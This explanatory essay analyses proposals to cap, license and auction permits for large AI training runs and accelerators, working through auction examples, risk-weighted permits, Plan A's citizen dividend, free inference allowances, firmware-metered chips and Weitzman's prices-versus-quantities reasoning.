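# Selling scarce licences for large AI training runs and accelerators: prices, reserves and access

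## What is scarce and what a licence would permit

Licensing large-scale AI computing would let a government decide who may train the most powerful AI models, or who may buy the specialised chips needed to train them. If the government also limited the number of licences, it would have to choose among the applicants and decide what the winners pay. Governments already limit other rights, such as the right to use radio frequencies, to emit carbon and, in some cities, to own a car, and they have often auctioned them. For AI, the idea exists mainly in a handful of recent proposals.

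### Training runs, accelerators and thresholds

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer passes a huge body of data through the model, and software adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the outputs improve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most computation-heavy part of building a model. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares this count to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is then like the speedometer reading.

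Ordinary processors would take far too long over this, so developers use accelerators, chips that perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from a research group that tracks the industry, puts the price of Nvidia's H100 at $34,000 on its release in 2022, and a leading AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. Since accelerators differ greatly in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs, Google's accelerators, that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A quota based on the number of chips would have missed a good part of that growth.

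Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one H100 running for an hour) and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. At about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, though larger ones have very probably followed. Epoch AI (2026) finds that since 2020 the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold. If that trend held, a leading run one year after Grok 4 cost roughly $1.7 billion.

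To turn FLOP into money, Epoch AI uses this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Suppose that chips achieve 40% of their peak in practice (their utilisation) and the price is $2 per chip-hour, roughly what the Grok 4 figures imply. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, and a developer that wants to finish in three months needs about 32,500 H100s. A limit on runs therefore also indirectly limits the use of chips, and vice versa.

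Several governments have made the size of a training run a trigger for regulation, known as a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a run that would cost about $14 million on the assumptions above. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a developer that crosses it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Governments use computation as the trigger because it tracks a model's capabilities, though imperfectly, and because a regulator can estimate it before anyone deploys the model. But a threshold does not limit how many developers cross it. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027, all of which would be covered by a rule that applies above that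 level.

### Licences that run out

A licence can work like a driving licence, which anyone who passes the test can have. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a scheme of this sort. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, meaning those larger than any yet carried out. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually regulators might approve particular runs in advance, as they do with rocket launches. A company that refused oversight would no longer be able to accumulate the necessary chips. However demanding the test, approving one developer would not prevent another from being approved.

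A limited licence is more like a taxi permit in a city that caps its taxis. The regulator fixes the number of permits, and it needs a rule for choosing among qualified applicants only when they outnumber the permits. That rule could be a price, an official ranking or a lottery. A government could use both kinds of licence at once, with a safety test to decide who may bid and an auction to decide who wins. The auction cannot replace the test, because willingness to pay is not evidence of care.

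A cap on training runs has to be quite low to have any effect. Belfield thought in September 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, and that a company capable of frontier runs would carry out only one or two a year. That makes between five and twenty runs a year, so a cap of 25 would have left every permit worthless. But slow approvals can create a cap even if no legislature has voted for one. If a regulator has the staff to examine only six safety arguments a year, it can approve at most six runs.

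### Shortages and caps

Accelerators would be scarce even without government limits. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces the current shortage to manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and in November 2025 its chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer.

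Much of the scarce capacity has gone to the highest bidders. AI companies outbid smartphone makers for production slots, and renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although computing hardware normally gets cheaper with age. CNAS warns that academic researchers may be unable to pay. But long-term contracts tie up some capacity, so latecomers cannot buy it at any price, and TSMC reserves some for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less.

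A cap set by policy would affect a buyer who goes without in much the same way as a chip shortage, but the economics differ. In a shortage, high chip prices give manufacturers a reason to build, and supply eventually catches up. TSMC's chief executive expected that to happen in 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. Under a cap, the number of permits rises only if the regulator issues more, however high the price. Different people also receive the money. In a shortage, the companies that sell chips and computing time collect the premium. Under a cap, the permit itself gains a scarcity value, which is the amount it is worth beyond the cost of the thing permitted because supply is limited, and whoever hands out the permits decides who gets that value.

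A shortage can also make a cap irrelevant. Suppose a regulator allows purchases of 10 million H100-equivalents in a year when factories can deliver only 8 million. A permit should then sell for nothing, or for whatever minimum the regulator has set. A year later the same cap could fall well below supply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, the 8 million becomes 20 million, and the permits cover only half of what factories could deliver. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. A regulator that misjudges this growth rate will also misjudge the price of its permits.

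### The run or the chip

A licence for a training run would go to the developer that wants to train the model, while a licence for chips would go to the buyer of the hardware, which is often another company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Google and Meta own very large fleets of chips and give part of them to their own AI laboratories.

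In an auction of run licences, OpenAI and Anthropic would bid against Google and Meta. In an auction of chip licences, the bidders would be the companies that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, and they would presumably try to recover the cost by charging more. There are few such companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google also trains models that compete with those of its customers, which gives it a reason to want chip licences beyond the income from renting out the chips.

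A limit on chips would affect much more than the training of frontier models. Much of the world's AI computing takes place outside the top laboratories. Even OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 computing for research and training, and the rest to serve its users. If 2024 is a guide, most of the research and training half went to experiments rather than the final runs that a threshold is meant to cover. A chip cap aimed at a few dozen very large runs would therefore also raise costs for people who have never trained a large model.

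Licensing the run is a narrower measure, but it requires a definition of a run. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model acquires its general knowledge. The EU also counts later refinement and the computation used to produce synthetic training data. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would instead have treated a finished model as a new one if its further training, known as fine-tuning, used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues warn that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one, and that developers now get some of their gains from computation the model performs while answering a question. A developer short of run permits would have an incentive to move work into whichever stage the permit doesn't cover.

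Chips are easier to police. They are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, as Sastry and colleagues stress, so a government can count and withhold them, which it can hardly do with data or algorithms. Chips also stay useful for years. For leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A bidder for a chip licence would therefore be paying for several years of use, whereas a run licence covers a single run.

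### How a uniform-price auction works

When permits are identical, a regulator can sell them together in a uniform-price auction, in which every winner pays the same amount per permit. Suppose the regulator offers four permits, each allowing one training run of up to 10²⁶ FLOP. Four developers bid what a permit is worth to them after the cost of chips and electricity.

| Developer | Bid for a first permit | Bid for a second permit |
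|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $70 million |
| B | $90 million | $60 million |
| C | $50 million | none |
| D | $20 million | none |

The regulator accepts the four highest of the six bids, which are $100 million, $90 million, $70 million and $60 million. A and B get two permits each. Each permit sells for the highest losing bid, C's $50 million, so the regulator collects $200 million. (Some auctions use the lowest winning bid instead, which here would be $60 million.) The $50 million is a fair measure of a permit's scarcity value, because it is what the next developer would have paid.

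When a few large buyers dominate, one of them can gain under this rule by bidding for fewer permits than it wants. If A bids for only one permit, the four highest bids are 100, 90, 60 and 50, and the price drops to D's $20 million. A then gains $80 million, compared with the $70 million it would gain by bidding honestly ($50 million on the first permit and $20 million on the second). C gets a permit that was worth more to A, and the regulator's revenue falls from $200 million to $80 million. A reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell, can remove the incentive to hold back. With a reserve of $40 million, A would gain only $60 million by bidding for one permit, less than the $70 million from bidding honestly.

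### The law in December 2026

As of December 2026, no government appears to limit the number of training runs or auction permission for them. The EU places duties on developers who cross its compute threshold but does not limit how many may cross it. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

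American states have since passed laws of their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) called a first among the states. None of the three laws sets a quota, so a developer that publishes, reports and submits to audit may train as many models as it can afford. The closest thing to a limited licence now in force is the set of capped and taxed US permissions to sell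 Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

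## Proposals to cap and sell computing permits

Three proposals from 2026 would require companies to hold permits for computing power, but they differ on what the permits cover and whether anyone should pay for them. In January, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) suggested free permits for inference, which means running a finished model to answer its users. In February, Joel Christoph's World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposed tradable permits for large training runs, with riskier developers needing more of them. In July, *AI 2040*, by the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, described a future in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, limit the production of accelerators and robots, and charge for the permits. The group calls this course Plan A and recommends it as the least bad plan it knows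 of, but does not present it as a prediction.

The idea that governments might allocate computing power is a little older. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues listed allocation among the ways a government could use its control over chips, but they mainly meant steering computing power towards useful projects, for instance by paying for researchers' access. They also warned that a badly designed scheme could concentrate power. That risk is greater with capped permits, because they are valuable and somebody has to hand them out.

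| | Christoph | AI Futures Project (Plan A) | Bornstein and Bedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the cap | Computation in high-stakes training runs | Production of accelerators and robots | Power used for inference |
| Unit | Computation, adjusted for risk | One robot; one H100-equivalent | Power, e.g. one megawatt |
| Issuer | A regulator, national or international | Governments under a US–China agreement | A "governing body" |
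| First allocation | Auction | Sale at the market price | Free, by formula |
| Trading | Yes | Yes | Yes, and companies may save allowances for later years |
| Who gets the money | Audit and safety work, especially in poorer countries | Mostly American adults, as a dividend | Companies with allowances to spare |
| Enforcement | Random audits, rising penalties | Registration, inspection, eventually remote shutdown | Penalties and taxes for overuse |

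### Charging riskier developers more

In Christoph's scheme a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and limits the total computation for such runs in each period. Independent evaluators then look at each developer's safeguards and at the risk of misuse, and their findings set a multiplier:

permits needed = computation × risk multiplier

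Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose one permit covers 10²⁵ FLOP and sells for $5 million, and two developers each plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 | 10 |
| Risk multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Permits needed | 8 | 15 |
| Cost of permits | $40 million | $75 million |

B pays $35 million more than A for the same amount of training. The computing itself would cost each of them about $140 million. If B could bring its multiplier down to 1.0 by spending $20 million on security and testing, it would need five fewer permits and save $25 million, more than it spent. If permits sold for $3 million, it would save only $15 million and would do better to leave its safeguards as they are. B would break even at a permit price of $4 million.

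The reward for safety depends on the price of a permit. If the regulator issues too many permits and the price falls to zero, B pays no more than A and the multiplier has no effect. Christoph acknowledges that roughly the same thing happened early in the European carbon market, which had too many permits and a price crash before regulators tightened the cap. A price floor is the usual remedy, but Christoph doesn't discuss one.

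The multiplier also makes the cap on total training depend on developers' ratings. With 100 permits on sale, the industry could carry out 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training if every developer were rated 0.8, but only about 6.7 × 10²⁶ if every developer were rated 1.5. This may be appropriate, since a government might well want careful developers to train more. But it would be awkward for a government that had promised another country to stay below a fixed total.

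Evaluators also can't test a model before it is trained, so before a run they can judge only the developer's security, plans and record with earlier models. A regulator could instead wait until after the run to decide how many permits the developer owes, much as carbon markets collect permits for gas that polluters have already emitted. A developer whose model turned out more dangerous than expected would then have to buy extra permits after already paying for the run. Christoph doesn't choose between these options.

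One weakness of the analogy with carbon is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while 10²⁶ FLOP might produce a model that predicts the weather or one that helps attackers break into a power grid. Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, but replies that the multiplier corrects for some of the difference and that permits would be only one layer of regulation alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses.

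This is a fair reply, but it weakens Christoph's reason for regulating computation, which is that a regulator can measure it, whereas rules about what a model can do involve subjective judgement. Whether a developer deserves 0.8 or 1.5 is also a subjective judgement, and in the example it is worth $35 million. Christoph points out that bank regulators face the same problem, since they require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because before the 2008 financial crisis banks bought heavily into mortgage securities that had low official risk weights and turned out to be very risky.

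Bornstein and Bedi mention another option, a refundable deposit, which would tie payment more closely to harm. A developer would pay the deposit before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model had caused no safety problems after a set period. Nobody would have to estimate the risk in advance. But the deposit would cover little of the damage if the harm were large enough, and it would not limit the number of training runs.

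### Selling permits and paying out the proceeds

The AI Futures Project imagines a much larger market. Under Plan A, the participating countries let their production of robots and computing hardware grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies want far more, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The government pays out most of the fees for both kinds of permit as a Citizen's Dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* (2026) puts the dividend at $45,000 per American adult in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The United States would also send an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults in other countries, excluding China, which would have its own boom.

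The figures for 2032 are roughly consistent, although the following arithmetic is not the AI Futures Project's own. If the number of robots quadruples to 80 million, 60 million of them are new, and permits for those at $200,000 each would raise $12 trillion. A $45,000 dividend for roughly 275 million American adults would cost $12.4 trillion. The robot permits alone would therefore almost pay for the dividend, but the payments abroad would require another $4.8 trillion if they began in the same year.

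The same sum limits what an accelerator permit could cost. If the dividend takes more than half of all permit fees, total fees come to between $12.4 trillion and about $24.8 trillion. Subtracting the $12 trillion from robot permits leaves between $0.4 trillion and $12.8 trillion from accelerators. Fourfold growth to 5 billion H100-equivalents means 3.75 billion new ones, so each permit would cost between about $100 and $3,400. This range assumes that a company pays once for each new machine. If the 80 million robots are a year's production, or if every robot needs a new permit each year, robot permits would bring in $16 trillion instead.

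Whether companies pay once or every year matters a good deal, because a government that sells permanent permits earns money only while the number of machines is growing, but it would owe the dividend every year.

Accounts of the plan also differ on how fast production may grow. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, describe a limit of one doubling a year, not a quadrupling. Starting from 80 million robots in 2032, the two rules lead to very different markets:

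| | Fourfold growth | One doubling |
|---|---|---|
| New robots in 2032 | 60 million | 40 million |
| Fees in 2032 at $200,000 a permit | $12 trillion | $8 trillion |
| New robots in 2035 | 3.84 billion | 320 million |
| Permit price that would fund $1 million per adult in 2035, from robots alone | about $72,000 | about $860,000 |

With fourfold growth, the dividend could rise about 22-fold in three years while the price of a permit fell by almost two-thirds. With one doubling a year, the price would have to more than quadruple. The dividend figures are not settled either. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not a listed author, reports that the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and is $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander (2026) adds in *Introducing Plan A* that the payment is tied to the amount of computing power and that the dollar amounts are adjusted for extreme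 deflation.

All of these sums are based on an economy unlike today's. Twelve trillion dollars is roughly two-fifths of what the United States now produces in a year. Rodriguez and Cox put growth in the scenario at about 85% a year by 2032–33, which would make such fees affordable. At present, a limit of fourfold growth would have no effect on accelerators, because their production is growing more slowly than that, and permits for them would be worthless until production sped up. The dividend depends on the $200,000 figure, which is a forecast of what people would pay for robots in the middle of an AI boom.

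If the boom did come, charging for hardware might be a sensible way to share the gains. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys policies, including state-issued permits for computing power and robots, for an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Once software can do all the thinking, anyone with spare hardware can run more copies of it, so the machines that run the software or carry out its instructions become scarce. In the paper's model, the share of income going to owners of physical capital then approaches 100%, while the shares going to human labour and AI software approach zero.

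A tax on AI's output, such as a charge on each piece of text a model generates, is a poor long-term source of revenue. A charge on chips and robots would instead fall on the part of the economy that earns the money. Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a share of capital, or paying a basic income out of capital taxes. They also note that a payment fixed in dollars would soon become trivial in such an economy, which is a good reason to tie it to the amount of capital, as Plan A does with computing power. They expect owners to move capital abroad unless countries act together. Plan A's joint regime would prevent some of this, as long as the agreement lasted.

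### Giving allowances away

Bornstein and Bedi want cheaper access to AI and lower emissions, and they are much less concerned with catastrophic risk. They leave training uncapped because they think a cap would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Companies earn much of their money from inference, which uses a lot of computation. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI answered about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or close to 10²⁷ FLOP a year.

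Companies above a certain size would receive allowances free, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a charge would drive them to countries without one. They call this "AI leakage", after the carbon leakage that worries climate regulators. They describe two ways to share out the allowances. Under grandfathering, a company gets a fraction of what it used in the past:

allowances = reduction factor × historical use

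A company that used 100 megawatts in the base period would get 90 if the factor were 0.9. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, because grandfathering gives companies less reason to invest in efficient technology:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the amount of computation a company performs for its users. The benchmark is the power a reasonably efficient company would need per unit of computation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

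For example, two companies each perform 100 units of computation, with a benchmark of one megawatt per unit and an assistance factor of 1, so each receives 100 allowances. The first needs only 0.8 megawatts per unit, so it uses 80 allowances and can sell 20. The second needs 1.2 megawatts per unit and has to buy those 20. If the regulator had cut the second company's factor to 0.9 for an earlier violation, it would have received 90 allowances and needed 30 more. The first company has only 20 to sell, so the second would still be 10 short and would have to become more efficient, serve fewer users or pay the penalty.

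A company that can sell a spare allowance has a reason to save power, and Bornstein and Bedi set out to prove that their scheme reduces computation. In their model, a company that performs x units of computation gets worse results when x is small and pays a running cost of *a* for each unit. It chooses x to maximise −1/xᵏ − ax, where k describes how quickly the results improve with more computation. Without a cap, the best choice is

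x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With a market in which the right to perform one more unit costs *b*, it becomes

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The second amount is always smaller. If *k* is 1 and both *a* and *b* are 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the second formula, because a company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it for *b*, whether it bought the allowance or received it free. So in this model, giving allowances away instead of auctioning them changes who gets the money but not how much anyone computes.

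The proof treats a company's allowances as fixed, but the benchmarking formula ties them to output. A company that performs one more unit of computation uses up some allowances and earns others. If its efficiency exactly matches the benchmark and the assistance factor is 1, it earns back as many as it uses. The extra unit then costs *a*, the same as without any scheme, so the company has no reason to compute less. A company more efficient than the benchmark earns back more than it uses, which gives it a reason to compute more.

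In the two-company example, suppose k is 1, the running cost is 0.01, an allowance also costs 0.01, and each company immediately earns allowances for whatever it computes. The efficient company then goes from 10 units of computation to about 11.2, and the other drops from 10 to 9.1. Total computation goes up slightly, and total power use hardly changes.

Companies would still gain from using less power per unit, which is what Bornstein and Bedi most want to encourage. But their scheme would work better as an efficiency standard than as a cap. If both companies doubled their output at the same efficiency, the formula would give each 200 allowances, and their combined power use could double to 400 megawatts. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies improve, but this would reduce total power use only if the benchmark tightened faster than demand grew.

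A regulator could weaken the link by measuring output over earlier years. Bornstein and Bedi cite the EU's two-year rolling average as an example. Under that rule, a company that performed 50 units two years ago and 100 last year would get 75 allowances. If it performed 200 units this year at benchmark efficiency, it would need 200. The shortfall would hurt fast-growing companies most, and many of them are young.

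Bornstein and Bedi expect opponents to say that regulation slows growth and that the United States can't afford to restrain its AI industry while it competes with China. In reply, they cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which could not freely buy the best American chips and so found ways to train and run models with less computation. The example suggests that scarcity encourages efficiency. It is less reassuring about whether limits on computing would slow American AI, since American officials restricted those chips to hold Chinese AI back.

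### Keeping companies within their permits

Christoph would enforce permits with random audits and escalating penalties, rather than monitoring every run, to make cheating more expensive than compliance. In the earlier example, Developer B could save $75 million by training without permits. If auditors caught one such run in ten, the fine would have to exceed $750 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings. A small developer might go bankrupt before paying such a fine, so a regulator would need to audit frequently or have some way to stop the run.

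Chips could count their own use. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024), James Petrie proposed accelerators that stop working unless they hold an up-to-date licence from a regulator. In a metered version, the regulator issues a digitally signed file that specifies a particular chip and an amount of use. The chip checks the signature, adds the amount to a counter and counts down as it works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip shuts off or slows down until its owner obtains another file. The scheme doesn't require an internet connection.

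A regulator could convert a permit for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP directly into such a licence. The run takes about 70 million H100-hours, so the regulator could load roughly 2,150 hours onto each of 32,500 chips. Petrie thought that the H100 already had the necessary security hardware, and that a firmware update might add the feature to existing chips within about a year. An owner with the right equipment could still tamper with a chip, but tampering reliably with thousands would be hard. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) examines this kind of licence and another approach, in which a chip communicates at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. That would prevent an owner from combining many small purchases into one large training cluster.

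A counter on a chip records how much computing the chip has done, but not its purpose, which would be enough to enforce a cap on total computing use. Under Christoph's proposal, the regulator would also need to know which hours went into a high-stakes training run. Under Bornstein and Bedi's, it would need to separate inference for users from everything else. Much of modern training consists of a model generating answers and learning from them, which looks very much like inference on the chip.

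Plan A's enforcement would cover the whole chip supply chain, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Alexander, 2026). Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would have to publish basic facts about their training runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually, either the United States or China would be able to halt the chips remotely. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

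Critics called this a global panopticon, and Christoph also worries that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. Alexander replies that the United States already regulates drugs such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a record of each sale, and that most people never notice. Alexander guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

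The comparison with drugs reasonably answers concerns about surveillance, but Alexander's guess about prices leaves out the cap. Registration and inspections may well add only a few percent to prices. The cap also makes companies compete for permits, which adds the permit's scarcity value to the price. In Plan A, that value is $200,000 per robot.

Ordinary computers might eventually need permits too. Alexander reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's current phones and computers, too many for anyone to assemble secretly. If production of these devices were on course to reach about twice today's level, the AI Futures Project would consider a cap-and-trade system for them, or a redesign so that their chips could not train AI. Alexander doesn't expect cap-and-trade to be necessary for these devices without an AI-driven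 boom.

### Agreeing on a cap

Plan A requires the United States and China to accept the same system. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project considers China's agreement plausible because China is behind in the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie, and because it shares American worries about social disruption and catastrophe. But a tie should appeal less to the United States, which is ahead. The AI Futures Project partly addresses this by assuming that the United States has unusually wise leaders, though its scenario requires China to behave realistically.

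Even if the American and Chinese governments were both willing, they would have to agree on how to divide the permits. An equal number per person would give China about four times as many as the United States. Allocating permits in proportion to the machines each country already has would preserve America's lead in accelerators and China's lead in industrial robots, so each government would like that rule for one kind of machine and dislike it for the other. Leaving robots out at first could make the negotiations easier, but on the arithmetic above it would remove about half, and possibly nearly all, of the permit income in 2032.

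They would also have to agree on what counts as a robot, which might include self-driving cars and mechanical arms bolted to factory floors. If every robot needs one $200,000 permit regardless of size, manufacturers will build fewer small robots and more large ones that do the work of several. Counting accelerators in H100-equivalents reduces this problem, because a more powerful chip uses up more of the cap. Christoph faces a similar dispute over which runs are high-stakes, and expects some developers to split their work into pieces that each stay below the threshold.

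Another complaint, made in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), is that Plan A gives plenty of detail on making the world's computing visible and on the threat of mutual destruction of data centres, but almost none on the procedures governments would follow to permit or forbid a particular use. If officials can refuse a permit buyer without giving reasons, a developer can learn little from the market price about its chances of being able to train a model.

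Larsen's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), published the day after the plan, set out open research questions on whether the plan is feasible and desirable. The sale of permits may get little of this attention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, predicted that public discussion would reduce the plan to five points, none of which concerns permit sales: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten mutual destruction of computing power, and expect rapid change anyway.

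### Missing prices and reserves

None of the three proposals specifies a reserve price. Christoph mentions auctions but doesn't discuss a minimum bid, what happens to unsold permits, or whether the regulator should hold some back. The AI Futures Project's $200,000 is a market price in the scenario rather than a minimum bid. A minimum could matter early on, when a fourfold growth limit might leave permits worth nothing.

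Plan A contains something close to a withheld allocation. According to Alexander, it would give middle powers a share of computing power in return for joining the agreement, and it projects that about ten companies in 2035 will have at least a quarter as much as the leader. An ordinary sale would not guarantee either result, because the richest companies could buy most of the permits. The size of the middle powers' share, and whether they would pay for it, remain unspecified.

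Bornstein and Bedi's proposal would not sell allowances, so it needs no reserve price, but it does have a use for a reserve of allowances. If the regulator measures output over the previous two years, a new company has an output of zero and receives no allowances, whatever the benchmark or assistance factor. It would have to buy its first allowances from its competitors.

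## Fixed fee, auction or official review

Christoph and the AI Futures Project both fix a quantity and let a market set the price. A government could instead charge a fixed fee for each large training run and let developers decide how many to carry out. It could also allocate licences without a market, either by having officials choose the licensees or by lottery.

### Fixing the price or the number

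If a government knew exactly what each run was worth to its developer and how much harm it would do, a fee would work as well as a cap, because the government could set the fee at which developers would carry out the number of runs it wanted. The economist Martin Weitzman asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which works better when the government doesn't know these things. A government that sets a fee and misjudges demand gets more or fewer runs than it wanted, while one that sets a cap gets the number it chose, though that number may turn out to be a bad choice.

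Weitzman derived a formula for which mistake is likely to cost more. The original concerns something desirable, such as clean air. For a harmful activity it becomes

advantage of a fee over a cap = σ² × (v − h) ÷ (2v²)

Each further run is worth v less to developers than the one before and does h more harm. σ² is the variance (the average squared size) of the government's error about what runs are worth. A positive result favours the fee.

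Suppose the government expects the 20th training run of the year to be worth $50 million to its developer and to do $50 million of harm, so 20 is the best number of runs. Each run is worth $4 million less than the one before. The government can cap runs at 20 or charge $50 million for each. But its estimate is wrong, and every run is equally likely to be worth $20 million more or $20 million less than it expected. Developers carry out 20 runs in either case under the cap, but under the fee they carry out 25 if runs are worth more and 15 if they are worth less.

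If each further run does $1 million more harm than the one before, the fee is better than the cap by 400 × (4 − 1) ÷ 32, or $37.5 million. When demand is high, the five extra runs that a cap would have blocked are worth $300 million and do $262.5 million of harm. If each further run does $10 million more harm than the one before, the same five runs do $375 million of harm, and the cap is better by $75 million.

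So the choice between a cap and a fee for AI depends on how quickly harm grows, and there are no good estimates of that. If the danger climbs steeply once total training passes some level, perhaps because safety teams and regulators can no longer keep up with the new models, a cap is better. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the aircraft is inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but naming a price and waiting to see how many turn up could be disastrous. If each further run adds about as much harm as the last, say a little more fraud and spam, a fee equal to that harm is better, and the government doesn't have to guess how many runs there should be.

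Each further run could also add less harm than the one before. If thieves steal one model that can help design a biological weapon, a second such model may add little to the danger. This case falls outside Weitzman's assumptions. A fee or cap that only cuts the number of runs from 25 to 20 would do little good, because the government would have to stop the first dangerous run.

The size of a single run may matter more than the total computation across runs. Twenty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP use as much computation as two runs of 10²⁷. If only the larger runs can produce a dangerous model, a cap at that total would still allow two of them, so the government needs to limit the size of each run.

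The formula leaves out the government's uncertainty about harm because it affects both policies equally, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about value. For AI the two are probably related. A discovery that makes large models much more capable would raise both the value of a run and the damage the model could do. Weitzman shows in a footnote that such a link favours the cap, because under a fee developers expand when expansion is most dangerous. In the example, if each run does $10 million more harm than expected whenever it is worth $20 million more, and $10 million less whenever it is worth $20 million less, the fee goes from being $37.5 million better than the cap to $12.5 million worse, even with the gentle slope.

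Doubling the government's typical error about value quadruples the advantage of whichever policy is better, and the errors could be large because the computation in leading runs is growing fivefold a year. A government could reduce the problem by revising its fee often, and Weitzman notes that with instant and continual revision the choice between a fee and a cap would no longer matter. But a developer that has started a three-month run under the old fee will presumably finish it. Weitzman also suspected that planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer quantities, because a price can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances. If this reasoning is right, it favours a cap for the largest runs, but only weakly, because it rests on guesses about how harm behaves.

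Several governments might face this choice at once. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, found that when pollution crosses borders and each government acts in its own interest, each should still use the original formula with its own slopes. This result assumes that the governments' uncertainties are independent, which is doubtful for AI because a new training method can change demand in the United States and China within months of each other.

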